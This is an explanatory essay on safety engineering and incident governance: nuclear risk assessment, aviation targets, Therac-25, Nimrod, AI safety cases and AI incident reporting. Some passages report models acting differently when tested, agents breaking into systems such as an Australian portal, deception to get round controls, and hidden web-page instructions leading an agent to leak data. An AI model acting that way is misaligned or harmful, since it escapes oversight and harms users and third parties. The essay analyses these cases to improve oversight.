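Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the first serious attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. About 60 people worked on it for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over regulating reactors, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power. In a PRA, analysts estimate how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to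 them.

Rasmussen's team started with event trees. An event tree works forwards from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and splits in two wherever a safety system could work or fail. Seven splits give 128 possible sequences. For a large broken pipe, the team reduced these to 17 by removing those that made no physical sense. For instance, electric pumps can't run if the plant has no electricity, whatever their condition. The team then used fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail.

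Suppose a small pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and the emergency pumps fail 1 time in 100. Both will then happen together about once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up the frequencies of all the important sequences and estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. It expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant.

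The most useful results were about causes. Breaks in large pipes, the accident designers had worried about most, contributed only about a tenth of the total. Small leaks and routine shutdowns that went wrong contributed much more, and mistakes by operators or maintenance staff mattered in roughly half of the safety systems. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later combined a small leak with operator mistakes.

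The team was less perceptive about causes outside the plant. It judged that floods, tidal waves and earthquakes would hardly change the total, because designers had already allowed for them. It left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try it.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but criticised much of the way Rasmussen's team had used it. They could not tell whether the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much.

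Some of the errors that Lewis and his colleagues found made reactors look too safe. The team had too little data on failures, could not properly calculate common-cause failures and had used some statistical methods that were wrong. Lewis's group also doubted that fires and earthquakes mattered as little as the team had concluded. Other errors made reactors look too dangerous. In particular, the team did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as operators had done to save the reactor during the Browns Ferry fire.

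More care could not have made the trees complete, because nobody can prove that a list of accident sequences leaves nothing out. Even so, the group wanted the NRC to use the method more, mainly to decide which weaknesses deserved attention. The study had already led to the repair of a valve problem that contributed most to the risk in one type of reactor. But the NRC had not given small leaks and human error the priority that the study's results justified.

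A reply from the electricity industry's research institute, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, accepted most of the criticisms but defended the estimate. It calculated that the true risk was at most four times higher and probably lower.

The NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, describes what followed in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission disowned the study's executive summary, whose reassuring tone had hidden the uncertainty, and told its staff to be cautious with PRA. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, and its investigators called for more risk assessment. Wellock thinks PRA became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

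### Counting the melts since

The world's reactors have now run long enough to give a rough check on the estimate. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four core-melt accidents in power reactors over 14,766 reactor-years, up to the end of 2011. They treat the three melted cores at Fukushima as one accident because one tsunami caused them all.

| Basis | One core melt in how many reactor-years | Range |
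|---|---:|---|
| WASH-1400, 1975 | 20,000 | Upper bound on the risk: one in 3,300 |
| World record to 2011, Rose and Sweeting | 3,700 | 1,442 to 13,548 |
| American record, one melt | About 3,800 | 1,250 to 100,000 |
| Recent PRAs of 61 American reactors | 20,000 (median) | 10,000 to 250,000 |

The last two rows come from the NRC and refer to core damage, which is slightly less severe than melting. The ranges for the world and American records show the uncertainty in a single rate, at 95 and 90 per cent respectively, but the last range shows how much the estimates differ between plants.

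If the 1975 estimate had been right for all these reactors, about 0.74 melts would have been expected in 14,766 reactor-years, and the chance of four or more would have been about 1 in 145. The estimate was therefore very probably too low for the world's reactors, though its upper bound fits the record well. The industry's claim that the risk was at most four times the estimate, or one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, also lies within the range for the worldwide record.

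This is not quite a fair test, because Rasmussen's team studied two American water-cooled reactors. Two of the four melts happened in reactors of very different designs, one at Chernobyl and the other a gas-cooled reactor in Scotland in 1967. At the 1975 estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect about 0.19 melts in the United States' 3,840 reactor-years, with a 17 per cent chance of at least one. One has occurred, so we can't tell from the American record whether the rate is one in 20,000 or ten times higher.

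The estimated accident rate depends heavily on which reactors are included and how accidents are counted. Other analysts have included experimental reactors, or counted Fukushima as three accidents, and the NRC found that their estimates ranged from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500. The NRC objects to all such figures because they treat every reactor as the same and ignore improvements made after each accident. The objection is reasonable, but an agency that sets aside the accident record has to rely on its own models with no independent check on them.

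PRAs have improved since 1975. After Browns Ferry, analysts modeled fires in detail, and later work found failures that the first study had missed, such as leaking seals on the main cooling pumps. Some estimates for new reactor designs are now as low as one in 25 million reactor-years, but the NRC has warned that estimates below one in 100,000 deserve caution, because a cause nobody has considered could easily add more risk than all the causes in the calculation combined.

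PRA is more dependable for comparing two versions of the same plant. If an engineer calculates the risk with and without a second pump, many of the errors are the same in both calculations and largely cancel out.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set a target first and then asked manufacturers to meet it. The approach developed in Britain during work on automatic landing and Concorde, and European and American regulators later adopted it. A failure that could destroy an airliner may happen, on average, no more than once in a billion flight hours.

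European guidance for aircraft manufacturers explains the figure. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and regulators decided that they should cause serious accidents no more often in new aircraft. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic. They divided the limit equally among these, which allows each one to occur once in a billion hours.

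The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to crashes in general. If all the aircraft of one model fly 100 million hours before they retire, each kind of catastrophic failure has about a 10 per cent chance of ever happening.

For hardware, engineers usually meet the target with redundancy. If three units fail independently, each once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But if one in 1,000 of a unit's failures has a cause that also disables the other two, the aircraft will lose all three once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows.

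### Why testing cannot prove it

Suppose failures happen at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*λt*). After a run of *t* hours with no failures, an engineer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate so high that such a run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest remaining rate satisfies

e^(−*λt*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *t* ≈ 3 / *t*.

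Showing that the rate is below one in a billion requires 3 / *t* to be no more than 10⁻⁹, so *t* must be at least 3 billion hours. One aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft for about 340 years. A single failure during the test would make the required time longer.

Two papers published in 1993 worked out what this meant for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined the possible shortcuts. Engineers can extrapolate from the rate at which they find and repair bugs, but at such low failure rates this also needs far too much testing. They can run several programs written by different people, but then they have to show that the programs fail independently, and testing can't establish that to the required precision either. Knight and Leveson's experiment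 with students had already shown that independence is not a safe assumption.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, then sees it run for *t* hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. After a perfect year, for example, the chance of another is 50 per cent. Anyone who concludes from such a record that the program will run for a billion hours must have believed something close to that before the test began. Other evidence helps, such as a mathematical proof about part of the program or a good record on similar projects, but they found no way to make it enough to justify such confidence. They thought designers should avoid systems that depend so heavily on software.

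Aviation regulators require stricter reviews and tests for software whose failure would do more harm, rather than asking manufacturers for the probability of a software error. This is sensible, although nobody can convert the extra strictness into a failure rate.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run a million copies of a model at once and complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But the formula holds only if the tests resemble real use. Attackers search for inputs that testers did not try, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Each new model also has a different failure rate, so a developer can't simply add the previous model's failure-free hours to the new model's total.

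### The Therac-25

A calculation can look precise and still leave out the most important cause of failure. The Therac-25, made by the Canadian company AECL, treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. It produced X-rays by firing a very intense electron beam at a metal target, and without the target in place, that beam could kill a patient. Earlier models had mechanical and electrical locks to prevent this, but AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

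In 1983 AECL drew up a fault tree for the Therac-25, its radiation therapy machine. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation of the machine's accidents in 1993, found no justification for either number. AECL's analysts had assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and that software doesn't wear out, so they considered only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random interference.

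Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died from their injuries. In one type of accident, the operator had typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to the code for electrons. If she finished within about eight seconds, while the magnets were still adjusting, part of the program missed the change. The machine was then set up for the wrong treatment even though the screen showed the right one. Experienced operators were more likely to trigger the fault because they typed faster.

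After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a faulty switch and improved it. The company then announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Four of the six overdoses happened after that announcement.

If the figure of 10⁻¹¹ meant failures per hour, AECL would have needed about 34 million years of testing to demonstrate it. An analyst can calculate a figure that low from a fault tree in an afternoon if the tree omits the real cause of failure.

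### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case gives a critic more to examine than a single number does, because its authors have to explain why their evidence supports their conclusion. The method began in British nuclear regulation in 1965 and later spread to railways, oil platforms, medicine and military aircraft. A small part of a safety case for the AI agent that runs an online shop might look like this.

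| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will very rarely release a change that harms customers |
| Argument | Tests and an engineer's review catch nearly all harmful changes, and the agent can't avoid either check |
| Evidence | Results from 5,000 trial changes with deliberate faults, and a list of the accounts that can use the release tool |
| Challenge | An outside reviewer finds a password that would let the agent use one of those accounts |

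Even if all the evidence in the table were accurate, the claim would still fail because of the password, which is why the challenge matters. People who write safety cases have usually been asked to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson has suggested asking them to show that it is unsafe instead.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, said in a speech years later that the fire began when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). The fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling in the air. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review found that design flaws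 introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed.

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before the accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had spent nearly four years preparing it for the Ministry of Defence, at a cost of more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the danger of fire and prevented the accident.

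The review found that BAE Systems had presented the work as complete while about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open. The safety case covered the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although leaks were common across the fleet. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly, so hardly anyone challenged its claims.

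Haddon-Cave traced these errors to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. That record was weak evidence of safety. By the 3 / *t* formula, thirty years without such a fire rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one fire every ten years across the whole fleet.

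People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to search for dangers, and their work became a documentation exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes an earlier warning by the judge Lord Cullen that safety cases should be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written by the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", but the ministry kept the old name.

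### Safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on them in 2024. Safety engineers have many criticisms of the results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method.

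Their main complaint is that AI developers start safety cases too late. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. In most published outlines for AI, the safety case begins when the model already exists, and the argument for its being safe to release is that tests have not revealed serious problems. Feakins and his co-authors compare this with aircraft engines, which engineers consider safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, with tests as only one part of the case. An AI developer could similarly record why it removed texts about biological weapons from the training data, or why it rejected a type of model whose reasoning nobody could read.

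They also found missing arguments. In one template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results. The results show that the model failed certain tests, but the template still needs an argument that a model that fails them would also be useless to a determined attacker with better tools and more time.

The researchers they criticise have some answers. Several called their work a sketch or a template. Clymer and colleagues deliberately restricted their 2024 framework, which much of the later work follows, to decisions about release, and said that developers could adapt it to decisions about training. AI developers also can't calculate a model's behaviour from its design, so their safety argument has to rely more on tests than one for an engine does, however early they start writing it.

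The critics are still right about timing, and Nimrod is evidence for their view. Its safety case came more than 30 years after the design, when nobody wanted to change the aircraft and the safety case could only describe it. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model is in much the same position the week before release. But Nimrod is also a reason not to trust the established method too much, since an experienced manufacturer wrote that safety case and an experienced adviser approved it.

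Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. He thinks safety cases can distort people's judgement, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that he is describing a bad one. This doesn't fully answer him, because a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to write a bad safety case. Giving an outside reviewer the power to delay the release would address his objection better.

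### Putting numbers on AI risk

A safety case can be well argued without including an estimate of how likely an accident is or how many people it would harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers estimate both. Developers would describe each route from a hazard to harm, step by step, and assign a probability to every step. Independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the result with a limit set in advance.

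Developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do. Touzet and her co-authors argue that such a measurement is only one input to a risk estimate. A model that can help with a cyberattack will do more harm if many criminals have access to it and the targets are badly defended, but a test of the model alone measures neither factor. The few published risk models that include such factors usually cover a single danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom account for links between the steps that lead to harm.

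Those links can greatly increase the error in the final estimate. Suppose an accident requires five steps, and an expert's estimate of each step's probability could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the estimated probability of the accident is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√5, or 12, in each direction. If the expert is too optimistic about every step for the same reason, the estimate could be 3⁵, or 243, times too low.

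Rasmussen's team had the same problem even with records of how often real pumps and valves had failed, and the Lewis group found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. Developers have no comparable records for a new model. They also have to estimate what criminals and terrorists will do, a kind of risk that Rasmussen's team left out. Their estimates of misuse will therefore be less reliable than WASH-1400's estimates of accidents, at least at first.

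Touzet and colleagues accept much of this. They want developers to state their uncertainty, consult experts in a structured way and update the estimates as evidence arrives. They also point out that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm requirements that a system must meet whatever the calculated risk. Developers can't firmly guarantee how today's AI models will behave, so the researchers call for work on models whose safety developers could prove. Until such models exist, firm requirements are easier to apply to the equipment around a model, for example by requiring that its network have no physical connection to the internet.

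Risk models can be useful even when data is scarce. WASH-1400 correctly identified small leaks and human error as sources of risk, although its estimate of the total risk was doubtful. A regulator could reasonably use an AI risk model to decide which safeguard to improve first, but should be wary of approving a release only because its calculated risk falls just below a limit.

Some of the inputs are also much easier to check than the final figure. The NRC has compared the equipment failure rates in older PRAs with later operating records and found that they generally agreed. An AI developer could predict before release how often an agent will try to get around a restriction in a million real tasks, then count the attempts a few weeks later.

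## Investigating accidents and reporting near misses

A company can check its predictions against what happens after release only if somebody records the failures. Aviation has the best-known system for recording them. It developed piece by piece, often after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented.

### The Comet in a water tank

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets without knowing the cause. De Havilland's engineers recommended more than 60 modifications to parts that looked weak, according to This Day in Aviation, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

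The British government withdrew the Comet's certificate, and the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough looked for the cause. Search crews used underwater television cameras and had raised 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft by the end of August, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. One suspect was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads slowly grow a crack even though the metal could easily bear any one of them. An airliner's cabin stretches slightly each time it is pressurised and relaxes as the aircraft descends.

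To test this, engineers built a steel tank around the fuselage of a third Comet, with the wings sticking out through rubber seals. They filled the tank and cabin with water, then repeatedly pumped in more until the cabin reached its in-flight pressure and let it out. They used water because it barely compresses and so stores little energy, which meant the cabin would split without exploding. With air, an explosion would have destroyed the evidence. The cabin failed at the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including some 1,230 real ones. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and a recovered piece of its roof had a fatigue crack beside the window for a radio direction finder.

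In De Havilland's own fatigue test, a section of cabin had survived about 18,000 cycles, fourteen times as many as the Elba aircraft. But the engineers had previously loaded the same section to twice the normal pressure to check its strength, which permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the corners, and this slowed any later cracking. No Comet in service had carried such a load, so the test overestimated how long the cabins would last. A 1956 British rule, quoted in Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

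The 60 modifications had been sensible guesses, but they did nothing about the fatigue. It took the tank to show which part to redesign.

### Recorders and independent investigators

The Comets carried no flight recorders, so investigators had to infer the last seconds from wreckage, injuries to the bodies and a model cabin that they filmed bursting. David Warren, an Australian chemist who had worked on the Comet problem, thought a cockpit recording would have helped, and he built a prototype recorder in 1957. Australian pilots objected to being recorded, but several countries made recorders compulsory in the 1960s. Under a later compromise in American law, the NTSB may publish relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the audio.

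A regulator that approved an aircraft has a reason to blame the pilot for an accident. To avoid this conflict of interest, the NTSB left the Department of Transportation, which includes the regulator, and became fully independent in 1975. Pilots have a reason to say little if they expect a prosecutor to read their statements. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though the underlying facts remain available to both sides.

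The separation has limits. French judges convicted Air France and Airbus over Flight 447 fourteen years after the BEA finished its report. Independent investigators also can't order changes. In July 2026, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy was urging Congress to end a months-long standoff over competing aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

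### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong wind. The controller cleared it for the approach while it was more than 40 nautical miles away, without giving an altitude. The crew's chart showed a minimum of 1,800 feet for the last part of the approach, but 3,400 feet before a point called Round Hill. The captain noticed the higher figure but decided that the clearance allowed him to go lower, since he thought a controller would not clear an aircraft to descend into a hill. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountain at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people aboard died.

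Many pilots took the word "cleared" to mean that the controller was keeping them clear of the ground, while controllers thought that was the pilots' job. The NTSB found that the FAA had known about the confusion for several years.

Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same descent on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had recently started a program that let pilots report such incidents without punishment, and it warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's crews.

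### Telling NASA instead

The FAA started a national reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to punish most of the people who used it. Pilots were wary because the agency collecting their reports could also suspend their licences. So the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA runs, began work in April 1976.

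Anyone in aviation can report to NASA, including controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA analysts read each report and may phone the person who sent it for details. They then remove the name and anything else that could identify that person. They stamp the date on the part of the form with the name, return it and keep no copy. They warn the FAA or an airline about urgent hazards and put many of the anonymous reports in a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports.

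The protection has two parts. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish the person who sent it. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person

- broke the rule inadvertently,
- sent the report within ten days,
- has had no FAA violation in the previous five years, and
- was competent and qualified to do the job.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does not protect people who report crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports on with the reporter's name attached. The protection covers honest mistakes that ended harmlessly, which investigators would otherwise never hear about.

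The reports are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Suppose pilots stray from their altitude 200 times a year near one airport and 100 times near another. At the first, pilots report 20 per cent of these errors. At the second, software flags every error to the FAA, so pilots report 60 per cent to protect themselves. The database will contain 40 reports from the first airport and 60 from the second, which makes the safer airport look worse. NASA warns users about this. A count does give a minimum, since at least that many people reported the problem.

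A record of near misses is also useless if nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined existing records for the 39 months before the crash and found that airliners and helicopters there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

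### How much reporting contributed

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 how the risk of dying on a commercial flight had changed worldwide.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---:|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39. These figures don't show that the reporting system, which began near the end of the first period, caused the drop. They cover the whole world, including many countries that had no such system for years afterwards. The accident rate of jet airliners had also dropped steeply during the 1960s, before NASA received any reports. Jet engines fail much less often than the piston engines they replaced, and radar, simulators and crew training all improved over the same decades.

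It is hard to tell how many accidents the reporting system prevented, because the TWA 514 crash also led to other changes. The FAA changed what controllers must say when they clear a flight for an approach, and within weeks of the crash it ordered airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground. Any of the three measures could have saved a later flight, and accident statistics can't separate their effects. The warning device is the most likely to have prevented crashes of this kind, because it works even when the crew has misunderstood the situation. Reporting probably did more to show engineers and regulators which problems to work on than to prevent crashes directly.

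### What AI developers must report

The main AI laws require reports mostly after serious harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the laws' definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Events short of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | None |
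| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after tampering with or theft of a model's parameters, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | Same as California's |

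The governor's office announced the New York deadline when the governor signed the act in December 2025, and the act is due to take effect in January 2027. An earlier version of the act would have counted only incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

Article 73 covers companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

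California's narrow exception for deception does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it. An agent that openly broke into a company's computers, hurt nobody and caused no catastrophe would also fall outside the definition. Several of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 were roughly like this, so the most instructive events may be ones nobody has to report. United's near miss in 1974 would not have been reportable under an equivalent definition.

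Sidhu and her co-authors concluded in July 2026 that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, whereas mature hazardous industries treat such tracking as a standard part of detecting trouble. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

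Public databases fill little of the gap. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media and counts only actual harm. A near miss inside a company reaches neither unless somebody discloses it. The databases also have no common rule for counting a fault that recurs in thousands of copies of a model, which could be one incident or thousands.

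Companies can't rely on software to notice everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. This is one reason to take reports from staff and users. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended doing so in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, before the state passed SB 53. They expected existing regulators to be able to act on many such reports without new powers.

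### Proposals for an American board

AI companies mostly investigate their own incidents and decide what to publish. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of it in August. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Australia's prime minister said the company told his government about the break-in on 10 September by emailing a general inbox.

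The United States has tried a similar board for computer security. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a review board modeled on the NTSB (PubKGroup, *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*). In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* to give the board a basis in law. Congress did not pass it, and in January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. Some members came from private industry, including companies that sold the kinds of products under review.

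Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 avoids both weaknesses. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations by statute. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms with Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and employ its own engineers and forensic experts. It could study both completed attacks and those "narrowly averted", and it would not assign legal fault. It would mainly investigate attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify.

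A bill with support from both parties would create a cyber and AI review board, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. The proposal followed a series of technology outages. Other bills address parts of the problem. Senator Mark Warner's bill, introduced on 21 July, would improve the tracking of AI incidents, but AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action since. In June, a House Republican proposed requiring AI firms to report serious incidents to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). A House subcommittee also drafted an incident reporting programme for the Pentagon's own AI, with protected disclosures. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes the programme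 as the first of its kind.

Congress had not created a board by 2 December, when the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the hacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats there promised investigations and new rules from January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

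### Secrecy, liability and lost evidence

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A full account of a break-in may describe a flaw that other attackers could still use, and an agent's logs may contain its users' private data. Aviation removes names from reports, which works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous report came from. A board could keep the details confidential for a while and publish the technical lesson first, although the public would then have to trust the board. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that companies had not been fully transparent about such incidents.

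Liability is harder, because lawmakers want companies to be open about incidents and also want to punish those responsible. The main American hacking law requires intent, and in many of the 2026 cases nobody had asked the agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the House hearing that people had designed the test environments and supervised the runs, and that the law can already require them to take reasonable care. Either approach gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep an incident quiet.

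NASA's system protects individuals who report an honest mistake, but not if there has been an accident. A similar system for AI could protect an engineer who reports that an agent got past a barrier, without protecting the company from liability to people it harmed. Companies would still need a firm duty to report, since they have more to lose from disclosure than a pilot who forgot an altitude.

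The last objection is that investigators may be unable to work out why an AI model failed. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into the way developers built the agent, the circumstances it met and its errors in handling them. If an agent sends private data to a stranger, for example, the software may have failed to filter its inputs, a web page may have contained hidden instructions, and the agent may have mistaken them for instructions from its user. To tell these causes apart, investigators need the agent's logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools it used. A company may have deleted some of this evidence within weeks. A House bill from July would require companies to preserve forensic records, including the model's parameters (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*).

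With those records, investigators could put the model that failed back into the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail, and see whether the failure becomes rarer. This was impossible with the Comets. The reruns would only be as reliable as the copy of the original surroundings, which may be hard to reproduce because websites change and other agents may have been involved. They would show what triggers the failure, but not how the model's parameters produce it.

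## How recognised hazards became law

Investigators can explain an accident, but usually only a law makes a whole industry act on the explanation. Most of the best-known safety laws followed deaths from a hazard that somebody had already described. For a few technologies, such as early nuclear reactors and genetic engineering, officials or scientists made rules before the technology had caused a disaster.

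### Steamboat boilers

In 1824 the US House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines on steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the proposal died because the session was nearly over and members had almost no information about boilers. After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the institute's researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure, and disproved a popular theory that water in the boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.

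Better knowledge was not enough to produce a law. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) describes the obstacles: boat owners opposed regulation, people disagreed about what caused explosions, and Congress was unsure whether the Constitution let it interfere with private property. A bill for federally funded inspections failed in 1832. Congress passed a law in July 1838, less than three months after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people.

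The new law, the U.S. Congress's *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives*, required a boiler inspection every six months. But a judge appointed inspectors only when an owner asked for them, and the owner paid each inspector five dollars. The inspectors judged whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the law required no specific test and set no pressure limit. The toughest clauses applied after an explosion. Courts were to presume negligence unless the owner proved otherwise, and crew members whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years in prison.

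A second act, in 1852, was much stricter. Federal inspectors tested boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure, set a limit on the working pressure, and licensed engineers and pilots. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That total probably includes deaths from fires and collisions, because the figures in Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852.

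Their yearly estimates for those rivers, combined here into longer periods, show how the risk changed. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1825–29 | 38 | 196 |
| 1833–37 | 23 | 220 |
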